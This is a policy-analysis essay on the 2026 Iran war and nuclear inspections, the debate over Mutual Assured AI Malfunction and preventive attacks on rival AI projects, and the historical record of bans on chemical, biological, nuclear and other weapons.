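On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, while negotiations were still under way. Their first strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. American forces concentrated on Iran's leadership and conventional military power, but Israel also hit several nuclear facilities. Two months later, the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed.

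This war spread far beyond the nuclear programme. It has killed at least 9,000 people across the region, and by November it had cost the United States about $48 billion. Iran attacked American allies in the Gulf and choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried a fifth of the world's oil. The IAEA (2026) reported that a drone strike in May damaged electrical equipment at the United Arab Emirates' Barakah nuclear power station, which had to use diesel generators.

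The nuclear programme was one of several reasons for the war. The American government also wanted regime change, and had condemned the killing of protesters in Iran. But Vice-President J.D. Vance described preventing an Iranian bomb as the goal of the operation, so the strikes of 2025 had evidently not ended the government's concern about an Iranian bomb, even though it had said they "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities.

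In June 2026 the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum to end the war. It required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for sanctions waivers, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The deal soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz. By 1 December the United States was blockading Iranian ports and talks had been deadlocked for months, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

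Almost 18 months after the first strike, Iran has no known nuclear weapon, which supporters of the strikes can cite in their favour. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in October that he had seen no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild its damaged plants (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). American analysts thought a bomb would take nine months to a year, and more time than that has passed, so the damage alone does not explain why there is no bomb. Iran may have decided not to build one, feared that its enemies would notice, or lost more expertise than the analysts assumed.

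Iran's intentions are hard to judge. Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* found no verified evidence that it had, but reports that Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former adviser to the supreme leader, suggested enriching uranium to 90%, supposedly for propulsion. Asharq Al-Awsat mentions calls within Iran to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it has promised not to build nuclear weapons. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 5 December that Iran was not considering leaving. But he added that membership had not protected its nuclear sites from attack, according to Tiền Phong's *Thổ Nhĩ Kỳ cáo buộc Israel cản trở giải quyết bất đồng*.

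The clearest loss since June 2025 is knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium. Inspectors once tracked it, but in the quarter before their agency's November meeting they visited only the power station at Bushehr. Cyprus Mail's *West presses Iran to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran replies that the United States, which sits on the agency's board, could use the inspectors' findings to choose its next targets. This may be an excuse, but Iran would have reason to worry about it, since its enemies have bombed it twice in a year.

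In September a new report raised alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, a nuclear site that Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). Without inspections, Iran cannot easily prove that such a site isn't used for weapons work, so the United States cannot easily rule it out. Debs and Monteiro expect governments to attack by mistake under these conditions.

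## Would threats of sabotage keep an AI race stable?

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and a state that expects this has less reason to make the bid. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. That September, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja defended the plan and compared it to the campaign against Iran, whose nuclear plants American aircraft had first bombed three months earlier.

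### The threat and its trigger

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to disable a threatening project before it is finished, whether they mainly fear that a single state will use superintelligence to dominate the rest or that that state will lose control of it.

The clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and design their own successors. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) distinguishes this from research in which AI only assists people.

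A worried state would begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage of a rival's training runs, then to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. Each step would show the rival how seriously the state took the matter and give the rival time to stop.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claimed that MAIM already described the position of the AI powers, because frontier projects were easy to spy on and disrupt. They also recommended that states make this mutual vulnerability more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, discussing what would provoke them, and not hardening their data centres so heavily that rivals took alarm. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, found it unclear whether MAIM was a forecast or a recommendation, but it is both, and a critic can accept one without the other.

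### Attacking before the event

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. But under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack, so the builder mainly risks losing the project.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that defeating a rival would be worth 100 to a state, and that nuclear retaliation would mean a loss of 10,000. A chance of retaliation just over 1% would deter it. Now suppose that superintelligence is also worth 100, that the project costs 20, and that the state gets nothing from the project if sabotage succeeds. The state will go ahead unless it thinks sabotage has more than an 80% chance of success.

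In an early critique, RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by letting a rival wreck it, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because a determined state would have to divert money from research to protection and would reveal its intentions by ignoring every warning. They also hope that threats aimed at the riskiest methods would steer developers away from them. These are real benefits, but they would only slow a rival down, not deter it from continuing.

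Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* raises a more basic objection, that nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to win by striking first, whereas MAIM makes the first strike a standing policy. Hendrycks and Khoja think the comparison with nuclear weapons has misled their critics. They argue that nobody needs to retaliate under MAIM, so it doesn't matter whether a state's forces would survive an attack, or even whether the victim knows who sabotaged it. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until governments can build something easier to verify.

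Given those replies, MAIM doesn't need some of the conditions that nuclear deterrence needs, but it still has demanding conditions of its own. A rival has to be able to see the project, know when it has gone too far, and stop it, repeatedly if necessary, without starting a war.

### Seeing the project

Frontier data centres are large, hot and hard to hide. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney agrees that China could probably follow the technical work inside American projects.

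It is harder to judge what the work will lead to. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a government might watch a project and still misjudge how dangerous the AI was. Developers might also learn to spread their training over many sites, or conceal it. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that language models will ever become superintelligent, so the Chinese government could be watching the wrong research. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, also raises poor observation as its main objection.

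A government that knows too little about a rival's AI project may act too late, or it may panic and attack a project that is years away from superintelligence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr were most worried about panic. They expected each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argue that any race to superintelligence would have this problem. Their plan at least adds talks and inspections. They are right that governments would spy on each other's labs, and consider sabotaging them, even if nobody had ever written about MAIM. Yet a declared policy of sabotage could make matters worse, because it would give officials a ready-made justification for acting on a doubtful report and give developers a reason to hide their work.

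### Drawing the line

Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress is gradual, so a state can approach superintelligence in steps that each look too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". An intelligence recursion may be just as hard to identify, because the automation of research can also increase gradually, with no clear point at which AI stops assisting researchers and starts working autonomously.

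Vague threats can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they haven't said how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja note that no rival has tested the limit by taking down the power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has said exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that its aircraft would never be shot down.

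These examples are weaker than they look, because vague threats work best when the forbidden act is deliberate and easy to avoid. A government doesn't black out another country by accident or as a side effect of ordinary business. But an AI company might cross a rival's unstated line by releasing its next model, and its own government might not notice.

MAIM also depends on how fast AI advances. David Abecassis, another critic, argued that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. Delaney argues that MAIM suits only intermediate speeds. If progress is too fast, the rival misses its chance to act, and if it is too slow, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage for the rival to prevent.

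In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, compared the proposal with the usual conditions for deterrence and concluded that it does not meet them in its current form. MIRI nevertheless credits Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang with recognising that states cannot be expected to do nothing.

### Stopping it more than once

Defenders of MAIM have a strong case that AI projects are fragile for now. Their hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in a limited number of places, and the supply of new chips depends on a few companies. Iran already bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

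Disabling a superpower's AI industry would be a much larger task. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Companies could also rebuild what they lost or move the work elsewhere. Delaney replies that moving to hardened or scattered sites would take money and time, and the rival might catch up in the meantime.

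Even very effective sabotage would have to keep working year after year. If it had a 90% chance of holding a project back in any one year, and each year were independent, it would have a 73% chance of holding it back for three years in a row, but only a 35% chance for ten. Sabotage that reliable may be good enough for a temporary arrangement, but it is a poor basis for a permanent one.

Theft may be the gentlest form of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney observe that China could probably steal an American model and so stay competitive. A defender of MAIM, commenting on their article, counted this as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft would destroy nothing and might well provoke no response. But it addresses only the fear of domination, and if the model is hard to control, two governments would then have it instead of one.

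The defender also explained why a small lead might become intolerable to a rival. If AI compressed ten years of research into one, China's usual lag of about seven months would equal nearly six years of progress at the old pace. A rival that has been comfortable with the gap for years could therefore come to see it as an emergency, even if the lag stayed at seven months.

### Keeping the response small

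A saboteur may intend a limited attack, but the victim decides how to respond. Because AI is tied to the rest of a country's economy and armed forces, an attack on it could look like the start of a larger one. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would not be credible.

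Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the aggressor, and that a rival that sabotages the attempt is defending itself. Few governments see it that way yet, since training an AI is a normal commercial activity and firing missiles at a data centre is an act of war. But norms can change, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Mutual Assured Destruction would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930.

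Proponents' comparison with Iran has held up badly, since a regional war followed within nine months of the June 2025 strikes. Unlike Iran, China has nuclear weapons it could use to retaliate, which would probably make an American president more reluctant to begin sabotage and would make the consequences of a mistake far worse.

Delaney suggests ways that supporters of MAIM could limit the damage. Companies could build data centres in remote places, away from military bases and essential services, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They could also stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that a rival could see what they were doing and would have less need for missiles. It would be hard to win support for this, because criminals could also exploit any weaknesses left open for Beijing.

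### One chance in four

Delaney reduces the argument to three claims, with the United States as leader and China as the worried rival, and gives each a rough probability. There is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, there is a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives a chance of about 25% that MAIM will prove accurate as a forecast.

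The other 75% covers very different outcomes, which follow from the same figures:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not attack or achieves little | 28% |
| China attacks effectively and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down | 17% |

The last row shows the danger. Sabotage leads to a confrontation between nuclear powers in two cases for every three in which it leads to restraint.

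Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the restraint would reduce risk. Suppose that a long slowdown would cut the chance of losing control of AI by 20 percentage points. A 25% chance of getting that slowdown would then cut the risk by 5 points. If 30% of the confrontations became nuclear wars, they would add about 5 points of risk, and the two would cancel out for someone who thought both disasters equally bad. These additional numbers are invented, and Delaney offers the original probabilities only as personal judgements. On this reasoning, though, someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause could reasonably accept MAIM's dangers, while someone more hopeful about alignment could not.

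### What leaders believe about the prize

Governments might attack each other's AI projects whether or not they adopt MAIM. Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think four variables matter most: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic).

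A simple calculation shows how the variables combine. Suppose that a government thinks a hostile rival with AGI could do it 100 units of harm, that there is a 50% chance the rival would turn on it, and that an attack now has a 40% chance of preventing this. The attack is worth 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 20. If it would cost 30, the government holds back. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time:

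| What the government believes | Value of attacking | Cost of attacking | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI would be a serious threat (100) | 20 | 30 | No |
| AGI would be decisive (200) | 40 | 30 | Yes |
| Decisive, but well-protected sites cut the chance of success to 25% | 25 | 30 | No |
| Decisive, but the rival would turn on it only 35% of the time | 28 | 30 | No |
| Decisive, but retaliation would raise the cost to 50 | 40 | 50 | No |

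According to the passage Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. Leaders could hold these beliefs even if they were false.

Hawks also use these beliefs to justify racing. When President Trump wrote that whoever wins AI wins, his audience included the Chinese government. A politician who persuades the public that second place means subjugation makes the case for acceleration at home, but also gives the other side a reason to strike. In the example, raising the supposed harm from 100 to 200 was enough to change the choice from restraint to attack, even though the technology and everyone's intentions stayed the same.

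Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because officials who fully grasp how powerful AI might become could be more likely to use force. Advisers can hardly keep officials uninformed, since the heads of AI companies discuss these possibilities in public. But they can present a decisive advantage as a disputed forecast rather than a fact.

In a later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash also find that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This fits awkwardly with MAIM, because most discussions of it cast the country that is behind as the saboteur. A country that already had AGI would have a lead to protect, and it might find attacking easier and more effective. The United States was in a similar position with nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949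 and did not attack, so a monopoly does not always lead to an attack.

### If nuclear weapons still deter

James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, denies that AGI would give a country a decisive advantage. His example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet is quite safe from invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a country so much weaker than its enemies would have needed a powerful ally. Fearon sees little reason to think that the extra wealth from AGI could overcome a large nuclear arsenal if enormous American advantages in wealth and weapons cannot overcome a small one.

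He compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of escalation. The winner may be the side that cares more, even if it is weaker.

AGI could change this only if it enabled a perfect first strike or a perfect defence. Fearon has already cast doubt on a perfect first strike. A country whose missiles could no longer get through a defence would look for another way to deliver its weapons, and governments that cannot stop drug smuggling would struggle to be sure they had blocked every route. Turning new ideas into weapons also takes manufacturing, funding and military training, which gives the other side time to respond.

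Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. But he argues that if we assume AI could have any power we can imagine, the only sensible policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere, including one's own, since nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. He thinks the more likely dangers are terrorists with biological or chemical weapons and campaigns that destroy trust within societies. The United States and China would both want to prevent the terrorist attacks, and bombing each other's data centres would be a poor way to do that.

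Fearon's argument removes only one of the two reasons for MAIM. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, and a state that feared a loss of control might still want to stop a reckless rival.

In the same volume, Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, even if it is false. This is true, but Fearon's argument can change what they believe. A general who understands why a disarming strike would probably fail has less reason to fear one. Generals can also act on the argument by making their own weapons harder to find and disable, which protects their country from a rival's AI whether or not anyone has agreed to limit it.

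### Harder targets or calmer rivals

Mueller sorts the ways of preventing an attack on an AI project into three groups, which correspond to the last three rows of the table above. A state can make the attack likely to fail, threaten to punish it, or offer the would-be attacker something better. Punishment works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja treat secrecy as harmless to MAIM, but a victim that guesses wrong could retaliate against a country that did nothing.

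*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) focuses on making attacks fail. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry similarly resilient, to deter conflict over AI and protect American progress from disruption.

Mazarr proposes a broader plan centred on resilience. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, the reverse of MAIM. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, invest enough not to fall far behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population for attacks that use AI. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so there would be no single moment when one country could gain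 total power. In early 2026 neither government seemed to fear such a moment.

Supporters of resilience and supporters of MAIM therefore give opposite advice about protecting data centres. MAIM would keep them vulnerable, because a state that knows it can stop its rival's project later has no need to panic now, while the Rideout strategy and Mazarr's plan would make them hard to destroy so that nobody gains by attacking them. The second approach is better if the main danger is a needless war over gradual progress. But if one country were about to gain a decisive advantage, a well-protected project would leave its rival with no small-scale way to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country such as Russia, which cannot compete in AI, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader. It would have the strongest reason to act while the protection was still being built.

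A resilient leader would therefore also need to calm its rivals. It could, for example, assure them that it will not use an advantage in AI to threaten their survival. Delaney suggests writing this into the AI itself, so that American systems would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government and would block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. This raises a severe commitment problem, because China would have to believe that the rule existed and would remain in place. The United States may also not want to restrict itself in this way.

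Self-interest could make such a promise a little easier to believe. As Delaney points out, a country able to defeat every rival might still suffer for trying. It could lose trade, divert resources from its own rapid growth, and risk a few surviving missiles reaching its cities. In the earlier example, reassurance only had to lower the expected chance of hostility from 50% to 35%, which didn't require trusting the rival.

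Threats and reassurance can also work together. In 2026 the AI Futures Project gave threats of sabotage a secondary role, to help uphold cooperation between rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly describe deterrence as a route to inspections and enforceable limits. Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explains why such a threat might be less dangerous than an open-ended one. It is tied to violations of a defined safety standard, whereas a preemptive strike results partly from the lack of one. A government that knows the standard can avoid an attack by keeping to it, but under a vague threat against "dominance" it can only guess how much progress its rival will tolerate.

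## When have bans on a dangerous technology held?

A government can hold its rivals to a safety standard only if everyone knows what the standard is and can tell who has broken it. States have tried to write such rules for weapons since the nineteenth century. A prohibition regime is a treaty or shared norm that bans a technology or its use, together with any inspection and enforcement. Some of these regimes have lasted for decades. One failed before anyone signed it, and another was in force while a vast programme to make germ weapons ran in secret.

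### Why arms control is rare

An arms race usually costs both sides more than an agreement would, but states rarely agree, partly because each fears the other will cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why governments don't remove this fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like. Inspectors thorough enough to rule out a hidden weapon would also learn how bases are laid out and where defences are weak, which their own government could use in a war.

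Some invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose that a deal saves two states 10 units between them, compared with fighting or racing. One of them could secretly build a new weapon. Each year of trying costs it 1 and has a 10% chance of producing a weapon worth 60, so a year of cheating is worth 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. The other state can offer at most the 10 as a reward for compliance, and will withdraw it if the weapon appears or if it detects the work first. If p is the chance of detecting a year's unfinished work, cheating does not pay when

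(0.1 + 0.9p) × 10 ≥ 5,

which means that p must be at least 44%. If spies and satellites are that good, the deal needs no inspectors.

Now suppose spies would detect only 20% of such work, and inspectors would raise this to 60%. The inspected state could still throw the inspectors out and start building, which is worth 5 to it, so it wants at least that much from the deal. That leaves 5 to stop the other state from using what its inspectors have learned to attack. A deal is possible if that information would be worth 3 in a war, but not if it would be worth 7, even if neither side ever meant to cheat.

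In the model, a deal is always possible if inspectors learn nothing militarily useful, however tempting the weapon. This assumes that inspections can be made as effective as necessary, which is more plausible for missile factories than for biological weapons.

Iraq after 1991 shows how severe the trade-off between inspection and security can be. American intelligence infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have shown his enemies how to reach him. In recordings of his meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Washington took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman think fear of a coup explains the obstruction better than the usual theory that Saddam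 wanted Iran to be unsure whether he had such weapons. Iran now makes a similar complaint about inspectors at the sites its enemies have bombed.

Well-designed inspections can ease the problem. In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed inspecting any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised they could not accept the same terms in their own factories. Under the later plan for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors would enter only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was the banned type, without revealing the design of the others.

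### The dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the severity of this trade-off depends on how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy.

A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, so a navy can spot a violation from a distance. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations could also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity, so an inspector there learns little about the army. An inspector in a drone factory might learn trade secrets and the weaknesses of many other weapons.

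Control is hardest when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is everywhere. States then need intrusive inspection and cannot afford to allow it. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". They classified 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases:

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Military uses easy to recognise | 2 cases, both with agreements (early satellites, long-range missiles since 1970) | 16 cases, many with agreements (such as warships and aircraft) |
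| Military uses hard to recognise | 6 cases, half with agreements (such as nuclear and chemical technology) | 5 cases, one with an agreement (biotechnology since 1953) |

The other four cases in the dead zone are motor vehicles, cyber weapons, drones, and space technology since 1970. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall there too.

Weapons in space became harder to ban as space technology developed. In 1967, satellites did only a few jobs and American intelligence could tell what Soviet ones were for, so the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections. Ten years later, they tried to ban anti-satellite weapons. By then, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Talks failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A ban on anti-satellite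 weapons would probably have been easier to verify in the 1960s.

The pattern is striking, but Vaynman and Volpe judged each technology themselves, already knowing the outcomes. They also explain which agreements states can make, not whether states keep them.

### Eight agreements compared

| Agreement | Military value | Can outsiders see a violation? | Inspection | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
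| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | High | Yes | None | Rivals could build too | Limited battleships until 1936 |
| Geneva Protocol on gas and germ warfare, 1925 | Low against protected troops | Use, usually | None | Retaliation | Broken mostly against weak opponents |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Very high | Not reliably | International control of plants | Penalties with no veto | Never adopted |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Very high | Large plants, but not their purpose | Yes | Sanctions and pressure | Nine nuclear states today |
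| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Uncertain | Rarely | None | Weak | Most complied, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Low against protected troops | Use, usually | Yes | Sanctions and pressure | Declared stocks destroyed, but Syria cheated |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Use, usually | None | Weak | No known use in war on any scale |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Moderate | Use, usually | States report on themselves | Weak | Most complied, but five left |

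Inspection alone does not explain which bans held. The naval treaty worked for over a decade without inspections, while the Baruch Plan, which proposed the most intrusive inspections of all, was never adopted.

Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. It proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous step in producing nuclear energy, starting with the uranium mines. Once the authority was working, the United States would give up its bombs. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls worked out afterwards. The Soviets would have had to open up their country while the United States kept its monopoly under the American plan, while the Soviet order would have required the Americans to disarm before they could check what the Soviets were building.

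Stalin already had a bomb project and might have refused any agreement. But the Americans were also uneasy about inspection. A 1951 CIA report, which Coe and Vaynman quote, warned that thorough inspections would let the Soviets hide less but would also expose more American secrets.

The Washington treaty gave Britain and the United States equal battleship tonnage, allowed Japan 60% as much, and set lower limits for France and Italy. Violations would have been hard to hide because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought it would soon hear of any new one. The same powers could not agree on limits for aircraft, because factories that made airliners could switch to bombers. Checking a limit on aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover how low its military stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty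 called the "bareness of the cupboard". France relied on a British promise of protection, and might have stopped believing in it if the low stocks were revealed.

Naval competition soon moved to cruisers, which a second treaty limited in 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed in 1936. The Washington treaty saved a great deal of money while all its members accepted it, but it could not restrain a state that had decided to expand.

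### Gas

In 1899 the European powers agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915 and argued that cylinders were not projectiles. Both sides then used gas for the rest of the war, and it killed roughly 90,000 people.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession. Many states reserved the right to reply in kind, so in practice they only promised not to use gas first. That promise was much easier to check than a ban on making gas, because an attack leaves victims. Vaynman and Volpe see the narrow scope as a way around the difficulty of telling a weapons plant from an ordinary chemical plant.

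Despite the ban on gas warfare, Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. Iraq used gas against Iran and against its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s. None of the main powers used gas against another on European battlefields in the Second World War, although Nazi Germany murdered huge numbers of people with gas in its camps.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further by banning possession and requiring inspections. Chemical companies insisted on limits to the inspections to protect their trade secrets. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, under international supervision. Few other treaties have removed so much of a weapon that armies had used.

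The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on countries to declare their stockpiles, and Syria shows the weakness of that approach. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The deal removed most of a large arsenal and probably saved lives, but inspectors could not destroy what Syria had not declared. International investigators later found that its air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine on several occasions. Russia, which had helped arrange the deal, protected Syria from punishment in the Security Council.

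### Germs

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. His advisers thought germs were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield and added little for a country with nuclear weapons. They also did not want to show poorer enemies how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention then banned development and possession but had no inspectors.

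The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of its three custodians. At about the time it signed, it began hugely expanding its own biological weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on weapons that used plague, smallpox and anthrax. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but did not grasp the size of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

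The Biological Weapons Convention is the one agreement that Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone, and it went wrong as their theory would suggest. A laboratory that makes vaccines can make weapons with much the same equipment. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections, arguing that they would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories and still fail to catch cheats.

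An opponent of unverified bans can fairly say that the honest parties disarmed while their main rival prepared plague weapons. The United States and Britain could still threaten nuclear retaliation, however, and the treaty did not create the Soviet germ weapons programme, which began long before 1972. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. Without inspectors, the Americans could neither prove their own honesty nor expose Soviet cheating.

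Most countries gave up the weapons or never tried to make them, and the norm survived after the cheating was exposed. But the American decision came before the treaty, so the treaty explains only part of this restraint. The experience suggests that states can live with an unverified ban when cheating would gain them little they could use, but the same arrangement would be reckless if secret work could bring a decisive advantage.

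### A ban for most countries

President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. There are nine today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries were asked to go without a weapon of enormous value while the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China kept theirs.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed inspectors because spies could often find a nuclear plant but seldom learn what went on inside, as an American official explained in 1967. Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments accepted inspectors because a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about anything else. West German officials feared that the Soviets would use inspections to steal industrial secrets. But they also saw that inspections would let Moscow check that West Germany was not building a bomb, which gave the Soviets less reason to attack.

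The superpowers worked together on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the middle of the Cold War and pressured countries that hesitated to join. In the 1970s the United States used South Korea's and Taiwan's dependence on its protection to make them stop work that could have led to a bomb. Countries with neither a powerful enemy nor a powerful patron often had little reason to want the weapon anyway.

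India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. Iraq and Libya cheated while they were members, and North Korea left in 2003 while developing a bomb. Until the 1990s, inspectors mostly checked sites that governments had declared, which is how Iraq hid so much of its programme. Defenders of the treaty also have to account for attacks on suspected programmes by governments that evidently did not trust inspections to stop them. Still, about one country a decade has acquired nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared.

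### Lasers and landmines

In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States cancelled one of its own laser weapons at about the same time. Armies lost very little, because they had other ways to stop a soldier and could still use lasers to aim weapons or dazzle sensors. This case, which supporters of early bans often cite, mostly shows that states will give up a repellent weapon they do not need.

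Landmines were more useful. A campaign by charities and medium-sized countries led to the 1997 treaty banning them, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The treaty's members destroyed more than 50 million stored mines. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines on a vast scale. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty, and Ukraine declared it was suspending it. Unlike Ukraine, the other five had kept the ban through the first three years of the war, so they did not leave hastily. But they no longer wanted to go without a cheap defensive weapon that their likely attacker was using freely.

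### Why some bans held

The political scientist Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that neither the cruelty of gas nor its uselessness explains why states treat it differently from high explosives. He held that the 1899 ban marked gas as illegitimate before anyone had used it in a major war, and that later governments built on that idea. Nina Tannenwald made a similar case in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), pointing out that the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, even though North Vietnam had none to retaliate with.

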